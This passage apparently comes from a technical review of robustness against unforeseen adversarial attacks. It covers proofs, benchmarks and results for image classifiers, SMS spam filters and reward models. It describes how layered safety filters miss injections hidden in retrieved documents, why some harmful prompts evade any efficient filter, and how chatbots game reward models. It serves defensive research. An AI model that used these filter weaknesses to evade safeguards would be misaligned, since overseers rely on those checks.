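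To limit the gap, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. They define the *variation* of $h$ as the furthest apart that two attacked versions of the same input can land, averaged over inputs:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{a,b \in N(x)} d_h(a,b)$$

where $d_h(a,b)$ is the straight-line distance between the features of $a$ and those of $b$.

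Their theorem is then

$$R_T(f) - R_S(f) \le c\,V(h,T)$$

where $c$ depends on how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and how fast the penalty can change as the output changes. The theorem assumes that both speeds have a limit.

To prove the theorem, we compare the most damaging input in $T(x)$ with the most damaging one in $S(x)$. Their penalties differ by at most $c$ times the distance between their features. Since $T$ contains $S$, both inputs lie in $T(x)$, so that distance can't exceed the largest distance between the features of any two points in $T(x)$. Averaging over inputs completes the proof. The theorem means that if no attack in $T$ can move the model's features far, none can do much more harm than the attacks the developer trained on.

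The developer doesn't know $T$ and so can't calculate $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an *expansion function* $s$ such that $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor the developer might end up with. It must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the developer can lower the upper bound on the gap by reducing variation on $S$, without knowing $T$.

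Dai and colleagues prove that it exists for linear feature extractors when $S$ is an $\ell_p$ ball and $T$ adds another such ball, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. They also prove that in general it doesn't exist when $S(x)$ contains only $x$, meaning that the developer trained on no attacks, because every extractor then has zero variation on $S$ but some have large variation on $T$.

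The same reasoning rules out a guarantee for the picture spam. One possible extractor ignores words and reacts strongly to pictures. Its variation under extra words is zero, and no function can turn that zero into a useful limit on its variation under pictures. So the theorem can help against attacks that push harder on the same features as the training attacks, but not against attacks that work through something the training didn't cover. People who worry about unforeseen attacks often have the second kind in mind.

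Even where the guarantee applies, it can be very loose. For a linear model on CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers each, doubling the permitted change to each pixel lets the features move exactly twice as far, because the model is linear. The expansion function in the proof allows for at least 111 times as far. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose, and they leave open whether an expansion function exists for neural networks. When they measured variation in 315 saved networks for each source, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to relate source and target variation in all four cases they tried. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for networks other than the ones they trained.

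They also prove a tighter version of the theorem, which replaces $V(h,T)$ with the average of

$$\max_{a \in T(x)} \min_{b \in S(x)} d_h(a,b)$$

This is the distance, in the model's features, from the most remote new attack to the nearest attack in the training set. It is a sensible measure of how unforeseen an attack is. A message padded with words from a new topic is probably close to padded messages the filter has already seen, while a picture probably isn't. But the developer can't calculate this distance without knowing $T$.

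The practical product of the theory is an extra term in adversarial training, called *variation regularisation*:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{a,b \in S(x_i)} d_h(a,b)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training. The right-hand term penalises the model when two attacked versions of the same image produce very different features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8 per pixel, then attacked it with larger pixel changes, a different limit on the overall change, spatial distortion and recolouring. The share of images it classified correctly under all of these attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, so it still got about seven in eight wrong under at least one attack. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. All the attacks were of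 kinds meant to be hard to notice.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging attacked inputs is only slightly easier than answering them correctly when the size of an attack is measured as a distance and computing time is unlimited.

The theorem concerns a detector that can either label an input or reject it. The detector is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

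1. Run the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different input $x'$ first, then $x'$ is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and so within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives $x'$ is correct.

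Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, for example by reading 010 as 000, which is half as many as it can detect.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a developer can build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack. A detector of this type therefore needs an adversarially trained model underneath it, which helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues'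 margin detector, based on a similar idea, rejected far fewer clean images after the network had gone through adversarial training.

Tramèr's classifier is unusable in practice because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. He uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. A claim that a detector has 75% accuracy at distance $\epsilon$ implies that a very slow classifier could reach 75% at $\epsilon/2$. Readers can compare that figure with the best existing classifiers.

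Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies an accuracy of at least 56% at distance 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at distance 2. The claim for another detector implied 75%, where the best classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any in existence.

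The 14 include two consistency checks from the previous section. *Feature Squeezing* was among the 12, because its claim implied 67% on a large image dataset, where the best classifier reached 54%. *The Odds are Odd* was not, because its implied 66% was below the 79% of the best classifier in that comparison. Passing this test shows only that a detector's claim isn't implausible on its face, not that the detector works.

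If a very slow classifier could be much better than a fast one, the detectors might be as good as claimed. Tramèr says nobody knows whether it could, but he doubts it, because the shortage seems to be of data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does worse on new images. Bartoldson and colleagues later got much better results with far more computation, but they also used far more training images, so their work doesn't settle whether computation alone would help. A simpler explanation for the 12 claims is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

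Defences whose accuracy comes with a proof fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4 per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8. With current techniques, then, a defence that can reject inputs seems to withstand changes about twice as large with similar accuracy. If a spam filter could reliably label or reject every message with up to twenty words inserted or deleted, it could in principle be turned into a filter that correctly labels every message after up to ten such edits.

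### What the reduction leaves open

Tramèr's proof needs a distance on which two steps of $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. The usual measure for stickers, the number of adjacent pixels covered, doesn't satisfy this. If one small sticker is placed in the top left corner of a stop sign and another in the bottom right, each change is small, but a single patch covering both would take up most of the sign. Tramèr therefore leaves patch attacks as an open question. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between a message and a reworded version that keeps its sales pitch. So for many perceptible attacks, the theorem doesn't establish whether detection is hard or easy.

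The other gap concerns computing power. A detector has to work quickly, and a task that is possible with unlimited time may be impossible in a second. Ball and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there exist language models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish that any current chatbot is one of these models.

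Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker send any input and limit the computing power of both sides. They study the case where one side has the square of the other's resources, such as a trillion operations against about a million. For any classification task that a model can learn within certain limits, they prove that there is either a defence that withstands every weaker attacker, or a single attack that fools every weaker defender without standing out from normal inputs, or both.

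The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and builds the attack or the defence from the winner's best strategy. In the defence, one check flags an input when two models label it differently, which works because two correct labels must agree. The proof doesn't extend to generative tasks, because two good answers to a prompt such as "write me a poem" can differ. Gluch and colleagues construct one generative task where, with slightly less than the squared advantage, neither the universal attack nor the fixed defence exists.

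On that same task, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input succeeds where every fixed model of limited size fails. This is the closest thing to a proof that runtime checks can add something that training can't. But it is only loosely related to the checks developers use, since the task is built from encryption and the defence doesn't involve flipping images or misspelling prompts.

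For generative models, detection may not be the more modest goal that the first section described. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, identifying an attack is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output.

A defender who can delay decisions has another option. Suppose the spam filter collects a whole day's mail before deciding on any of it, and can set messages aside. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 result by Goldwasser and others that gives guarantees in this setting against arbitrary attacks, including unforeseen ones, however far they change the input. The guarantees hold only for sufficiently simple classes of model, and the method did badly when researchers tried it with deep networks under strong attacks.

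Palumbo and colleagues return to bounded attacks, using Tramèr's construction. They prove that a defender who sees the whole batch can tolerate attacks three times as large if it can reject inputs, although their procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical version scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. The comparison somewhat favours the practical version, because rejecting an attacked image counts as a success.

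### The arithmetic of two layers

None of these theorems deals with two separate detectors stacked in front of the same model. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attacks that each layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. The proof is just the definition of correlation, rearranged: for two yes-or-no events, $\rho$ is the amount by which their joint probability exceeds the product $p_1p_2$, divided by the square root. The formula is therefore exact for any two layers that examine the same inputs, however they work.

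Suppose the first layer misses 20% of attacks and the second misses 30%. If their misses are uncorrelated, the share of attacks that get past both is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, or 6%. If the correlation is $\rho = 0.5$, the share rises by $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.092$, to about 15%. The table gives the results for 1,000 attacks, of which the first layer alone would miss 200.

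| Correlation of misses | Attacks that pass both layers | Extra attacks stopped by the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 106 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 152 | 48 |
| 0.764 (the maximum here) | 200 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops 48 of the attacks that the first one missed. It would stop 140 if the two layers' misses were independent, but it misses 76% of the attacks that get past the first layer, compared with 30% of attacks overall. The gain disappears only when the second layer misses everything that the first one misses. Even at this maximum correlation, a developer who started with the weaker layer would cut the misses from 300 to 200 by adding the stronger one.

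False positives accumulate in the opposite way. If either layer can veto a message, and they wrongly flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless messages independently, the share they block between them is

$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

If two layers have false alarm rates of 2% and 4% and their false alarms are independent, together they block 5.9% of harmless inputs. Ten independent layers at 2% each would block 18%. The total is lower if the false alarms overlap more than they would by chance, and for the pair at 2% and 4% it can fall to 4%. Overlapping mistakes therefore reduce false alarms but let more attacks through, so an ideal pair of spam filters would miss different spam messages but wrongly block the same newsletters.

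With the previous section's mix of 9,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam, adding the second layer blocks about 353 more legitimate messages if the false alarms are independent. It also stops 140 more spam messages if the misses are independent, but only 48 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. The number of legitimate messages blocked is the same in both cases, so a second layer can add protection and still not be worth having.

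A layer that can't see an attack adds little or no protection against it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with assumed detection rates for an insurance company's assistant. The model lets through 40% of malicious instructions typed by a user, and adding an input filter and an output filter cuts this to 6%. The model lets through 80% of malicious instructions hidden in documents that the assistant retrieves. The input filter, which doesn't see retrieved documents, cuts this only to 76%, and the output filter cuts it to 42%.

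### Why separate layers fail together

Long before language models had layered filters, engineers tried to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews this work and concludes that using multiple versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but that we cannot assume the versions fail independently.

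One of their examples is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each possible emergency is a *demand*, a particular course of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. A program's *failure set* is the set of demands it can't handle correctly. Two programs fail together when a demand is in both failure sets, so how often this happens depends on how much the sets overlap and how often demands fall in the overlap.

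It's tempting to think that teams who never speak to each other will produce unrelated failures. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, trace the reason this is wrong to the idea of a difficulty function. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on demand $x$. Two programs written independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all demands, this is

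$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(x))$$

The probability that both layers fail is larger than the product of their average failure rates whenever some demands are harder than others. For example, if 80% of spam is easy and a typical filter misses 5% of it, while the other 20% is hard and a typical filter misses 80% of it, each filter misses 20% overall. Two independently developed filters would both miss 13% of spam, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

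The same models apply to methods for finding faults before release. Littlewood and colleagues show that the value of combining several methods depends on how effective each one is and how much the faults they find overlap. A developer who tests a filter with metamorphic relations and then with an attack search should therefore check how many of the faults the search found had been missed by the metamorphic tests.

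In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that this probabilistic approach also applies to security, including layers of defence. The formula assumes that both layers examine the same input, but layers protecting an AI system often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives. From separate measurements, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that a stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

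The more serious complication is that $p_1$, $p_2$ and $\rho$ all depend on the mix of attacks. Reactor emergencies aren't chosen to exploit flaws in the software, but an attacker can change the mix by sending only the kinds of attack that get past both layers.

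## Experiments that test models on attacks withheld from training

Attackers have good reason to try attacks that the developer didn't train the model on. To imitate this, experimenters train a model on some known attacks and test it on others, which stand in for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For a spam filter, they might train on spam that uses padding and test on spam that uses misspellings or pictures.

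The score depends heavily on how experimenters combine results across attacks. Suppose the filter catches 95% of padded messages, 90% of misspelled ones and 20% of picture spam. Its average is 68%, but a spammer who has tried all three will send pictures, and 80% of those get through. *Union accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model gets right under every attack tested, is an even stricter measure. It allows for an attacker who picks a different attack for each message, and as *S2O* (2026) notes, it can't exceed the model's accuracy against the worst single attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports both average and union accuracy for image models trained on one attack and then tested on twelve.

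### Images

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests models on photographs altered by six attacks withheld from training. One attack warps the image, three add fog, snow or a textured pattern, and two alter the pixels or their compressed encoding. The experimenters optimise each effect against the model, and light optimised snow does more harm than heavy random snow. A person would easily notice the changes at the higher strengths.

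Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with specialists that trained directly on the attack in question. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy and $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is that of the best specialist. A score of 100 means that withholding the attack cost the model nothing.

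A model with ordinary training averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. The best model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the overall size of the change, averaged 50.7. So adversarial training helped against attacks that look nothing like those used in training, but the average was only about halfway to the specialists' scores. Training on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together took twice the computation and raised the average to just 50.9.

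Training against a stronger version of one attack could make a model less robust to others. When Kang and colleagues raised the limit on each pixel's change eightfold in $\ell_\infty$ training, the score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average on the withheld attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a drop that testing only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have missed.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to 16 defended CIFAR-10 models and nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. It also scored each model relative to specialists. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, which means that every model had at most 3.3% accuracy on some attack, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

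The model with the best worst-case score used variation regularisation, the training term from the previous section, although a similar model without it scored 3.04. Attacks that shift pixels around were generally the hardest to defend against. Some methods that raised the average score left the worst-case score unchanged or lowered it. In separate experiments, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and networks with more layers generally did worse on both than smaller networks.

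More recent results look better, though they mostly come from narrower tests. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took image models pretrained on large datasets and adversarially trained them on six small ones, in 1,440 configurations. This training used a single attack, with changes of up to 4 per pixel. On two of the six datasets, the best configurations stayed above 80% accuracy in all five test conditions. This is very high for the field, but two of the conditions were clean images and the training attack. The three unseen conditions were $\ell_1$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks and common corruptions such as blur and snow, which are not optimised against the model. The best single configuration averaged about 66% across all six datasets and five conditions.

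*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Testing on several norms instead of only $\ell_\infty$ lowered their measured robustness by 12.3 percentage points on average, and by 23.5 points when only the worst norm counted. Models trained on $\ell_\infty$ were consistently weakest against attacks limited by $\ell_1$, the sum of all pixel changes.

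In *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), the best union accuracy over the three norms was 39.7% on a 100-class set of photographs and 18.2% on CIFAR-100, where the better of two earlier methods reached 15.9%. Worst-case robustness to a few bounded attacks was therefore still low in 2026, though well above the roughly 1% that guessing would give with 100 classes. This test is easier than one with withheld attacks, because the method is designed to defend against several norms at once, and the three norms don't include warping or fog. The results don't show that the problem *MultiRobustBench* found has gone away, because the tests leave out the attacks that did the most damage there.

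Defenders may not foresee how strong even a familiar attack will be. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at several attack strengths. The version trained on changes of up to 1 per pixel had 86.8% accuracy against attacks of that size, but only 20.5% against changes of up to 8. Training at 8 raised accuracy against the stronger attacks to 43.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.1% to 84.1%. Their own model, which takes the attack strength as an extra input, reached 45.2% at 8 and 93.9% on clean images. This nearly removes the trade-off, but only if somebody can tell the model how strong the attack is, and the operator of a spam filter, for example, usually doesn't know.

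### Training a model to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that ordinary adversarial training generalises badly to unseen attacks because it teaches the model to be confident everywhere inside $N(x)$. It does not constrain the model's confidence just outside $N(x)$, where the model may be confidently wrong. They instead train the model to become less confident as an attack gets larger, hoping that it will remain unsure outside $N(x)$.

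Half of each training batch is clean. For each image $x$ in the other half, the attack searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the model most confident in a wrong class:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

where $f_k$ is the model's confidence in class $k$. The attacked image then gets a blurred label, a mixture of the correct answer and an even spread over all $K$ classes:

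$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta^{*}\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the correct class. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, which makes confidence fall off steeply. With ten classes, an attack at a tenth of the permitted size gets a label with 41% on the correct class and 6.5% on each of the others. At half the permitted size, every class gets about 10%. The training loss is then

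$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}),\tilde{y}) + L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

with $L$ as the usual cross-entropy penalty. The clean half of the batch stops the model from simply being unsure about everything.

Stutz and colleagues' system rejects an input when the model's top confidence falls below a threshold. They set this threshold using only clean images, so that the system rejects at most 1% of those the model classifies correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

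The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training on the same half-clean batches. Both models could reject inputs, and the only attacks used in training made small changes to each pixel. The figures are percentage error rates among images with at least one attacked version that passes the threshold. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, calibrated | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
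|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change per pixel (trained) | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Larger change per pixel | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on overall size ($\ell_2$) | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limit on total change ($\ell_1$) | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Few pixels, any change ($\ell_0$) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
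| Visible frame | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The calibrated model did better on every unseen attack, often by a wide margin. Of these attacks, the visible frame is the most relevant to perceptible attacks. It lets the attacker make any change to a border two or three pixels wide, which covers about a third of a CIFAR-10 image. Calibration almost eliminated errors from frames on the two digit datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Because the defence mostly fails on these small photographs, it isn't reliable enough for road signs.

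These tests were fairly demanding because the attackers knew about the threshold and searched for confident mistakes, using seven methods and many restarts for each norm. Using several methods mattered on SVHN, where the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6% and all of them together produced 39.1%. Tramèr's theorem also gives a rough check on the CIFAR-10 result for the trained attack. About 32% robustness at a distance of nearly 8 implies that a slow classifier exists with about 32% accuracy at nearly 4. Hou and Liu trained an ordinary classifier that reached 66% at 4, so the CIFAR-10 result is plausible.

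Calibration also reduced the usual loss of clean accuracy. With rejection, the calibrated model's error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary adversarial training. This is a good argument for combining adversarial training with a detector, because the model then only has to avoid confident wrong answers on inputs far from the training data.

### Patches and augmentation

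Of these tests, frames are the closest to a sticker on a sign, but a real sticker can go anywhere. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues use patches as their example of an attack that a developer might completely fail to anticipate, yet none of their nine attack types is a patch. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) comes closer. Its image models were fine-tuned on photographs partly covered by geometric masks, then tested on masks with a new colour scheme or a 45-degree rotation. These changes are small, so a model could handle both and still fail on a sticker with a different shape.

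Data augmentation without adversarial training also helps against unseen attacks, but less than adversarial training does. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training image. It raised the average score on the withheld attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and accuracy on clean images from 94.2% to 95.1%. The best adversarially trained model scored 50.7 on the withheld attacks, but its clean accuracy was 76.8%, about ten points below that of the same network with ordinary training. A developer who can't accept that loss might reasonably choose augmentation instead.

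The evidence for using both comes mainly from experiments that add more images. On the *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard, one method of training on several norms scored 63.54 on average without extra data and 67.76 with it, and clean accuracy rose from 81% to 89%. In a more controlled comparison, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues added a million synthetic images to adversarial training. The average score improved significantly, but the worst-case score barely changed. More data therefore seems to help a model against attacks it already partly resists, but to do little against the attack it handles worst, which is the one an attacker would choose. Neither comparison shows what random alterations like AugMix would add to an adversarially trained model.

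### Spam in text messages

The most direct evidence for the spam filter comes from text messages. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applied nine attacks to a few hundred spam messages from a collection of 67,010 messages dated 2012 to 2024. Six of the attacks make visible changes, such as a space inside a word, a missing letter or a substituted word. The other three exploit how computers encode text, using characters that don't show up on the screen, lookalike letters from other alphabets, or codes that change the order in which letters appear. When the researchers sent samples between real phones, the invisible characters and lookalike letters arrived intact, but the reordering codes did not.

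The researchers first tested three spam-filtering apps that anyone can install. On ordinary spam, the apms missed 8%, 24% and 27% of messages, and they wrongly flagged between 4% and 13% of legitimate ones. The best app, Mezo, caught 89.6% of the selected spam before any changes, but only 47.3% after the researchers attacked it by inserting spaces and 41.2% after they swapped in lookalike letters. The other two apps' detection rates fell to between 40% and 55% under the same attacks. The researchers sent every message from a new SIM card so that the apps could judge only the content. A real spammer's number might have a bad reputation, which would help the filter.

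Salman and colleagues then trained seven filters of their own. The best used BERT, a language model that processes each word in context, and had 99.3% accuracy on ordinary messages. Before any adversarial training, it caught between 94% and 97% of spam under each of the six visible attacks, but only 41% with lookalike letters. The visible attacks were mostly easier for this model, but not for every filter. One older type of neural network caught 72% of messages with lookalike letters but only 50% of those with extra spaces.

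To measure how well training on some attacks protects against others, the researchers trained one version of BERT on all nine attacks and another on only two (inserted letters and invisible characters). The table shows the share of spam that each version caught under the seven attacks withheld from the second.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine | Remaining gap (points) |
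|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Similar-looking symbols | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Substituted words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Reordering codes | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Lookalike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues put the first five attacks in the same class as inserted letters. The gap is at most 2.3 points within that class, but 19.8 points for lookalike letters. They conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a class but not reliably between classes.

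The gaps support this, but they also reflect how easy the first five attacks were. BERT caught at least 94% of those messages without adversarial training, so training on other attacks could add little. Training on two attacks gave half of the possible improvement against extra spaces (2.3 of 4.6 points) and about two-thirds against lookalike letters (38.4 of 58.2). By that measure, more robustness transferred to lookalike letters, the attack from a different class. With a few hundred messages, a gap of 0.3 points is about one message.

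The comparison has two other weaknesses. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacked messages used to train the nine-attack version came from the training set or the test set, and any overlap with the test would exaggerate the gaps. The researchers also reused attacked messages for every version of the model instead of searching for new weaknesses after the retraining.

### Voting rules and false alarms

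Salman and colleagues then combined several filters under three voting rules. The first blocks a message if any filter classifies it as spam, like the veto arrangement in the second section. The second requires a majority, and the third requires all the filters to agree. Their best combination paired the BERT model trained on two attacks with two filters of different designs. Against lookalike letters, an unseen attack, it caught 88.6% of spam when one vote was enough, 48.6% with a majority and 20.6% when all three had to agree. The BERT model alone caught 79.7%, so adding the other filters helped only under the first rule. Under the other two, the weaker filters could override the BERT model's correct detections.

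Under the one-vote rule, the combination wrongly blocked 2.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.8% for the BERT model trained on all nine attacks. Going from three filters to seven, none adversarially trained, caught only slightly more of the spam with lookalike letters (85.0%, up from 83.4%) but raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 2.9% to 11.4%. Replacing the plain BERT model in the group of three with the one trained on two attacks worked far better. It caught 5.2 percentage points more of the lookalike spam and wrongly blocked less than 0.1 points more of the legitimate messages.

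These false positive rates matter more when spam is rare. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are spam, $t$ the share of spam the filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flagged messages that really are spam is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For the BERT model trained on all nine attacks, precision is 99% when half of messages are spam and 86% when 5% are. At the 5% rate, it catches 493 of the 500 spam messages in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flags 78 legitimate ones. Salman and colleagues calculated this only for the single model. By the same formula, the best combination catches 497 spam messages and wrongly flags 279 legitimate ones, so its precision is 64%. With seven filters, precision falls to 32%, so about two in three flagged messages are legitimate.

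The researchers suggest majority or unanimous voting for bank alerts and login codes, where a blocked message does more harm than a missed scam. That is sensible for ordinary traffic, but it would remove most of the protection against lookalike letters. The single model trained on all nine attacks might be a better choice for such messages, because it has a low false positive rate and catches nearly all of the lookalike spam. However, its training included lookalike letters, so this result doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind of attack.

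### Models that score text

Search engines score passages by how well they answer a query, and developers train chatbots with *reward models*, which score the quality of replies. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked both kinds of scoring model. Success is easy to define, since an attack works if it makes an irrelevant passage outrank a relevant one or a bad reply outscore a good one. When an attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a text, they count any rise in the score as a success, because the sentence shouldn't improve the text.

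The table gives attack success rates for the rerankers, which reorder a search engine's first results. The attacker could use up to 512 rounds of edits. None of the training methods used word swaps suggested by a language model, so every result in the column for those swaps is for an attack withheld from training.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
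|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Four methods combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training on edits gave some protection against other edits but none against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated insertion attacks but left the model slightly more vulnerable to edits. In reward models, however, training on inserted text also cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%.

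Even within the class of edits, the transfer was modest. Combined training with four methods reduced the success of the withheld swaps by less than two points. It did raise the attacker's average number of steps from 88 to 116, with failed attempts counted as 512. This increase is useful if each attempt takes the attacker time or money, or if the operator limits the number of attempts. It is much less useful against someone who can run the model on their own hardware.

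Tamber and colleagues also tried augmentation, which trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. It had so little effect on robustness that they left it out of the combination. The combined training had small, mixed effects on the models' performance on ordinary tasks. On a 100-point scale, average performance rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models.

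A further experiment used the hardened reward models to train chatbots. A chatbot in training is a kind of adaptive attacker, because it learns whatever earns a high score, including tricks nobody anticipated. An automatic judge preferred replies from the chatbot trained with a hardened reward model 46.5% of the time and replies from a chatbot trained without one 42.5% of the time, with the rest tied. The difference is statistically significant but small.

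### Does robustness transfer within a class?

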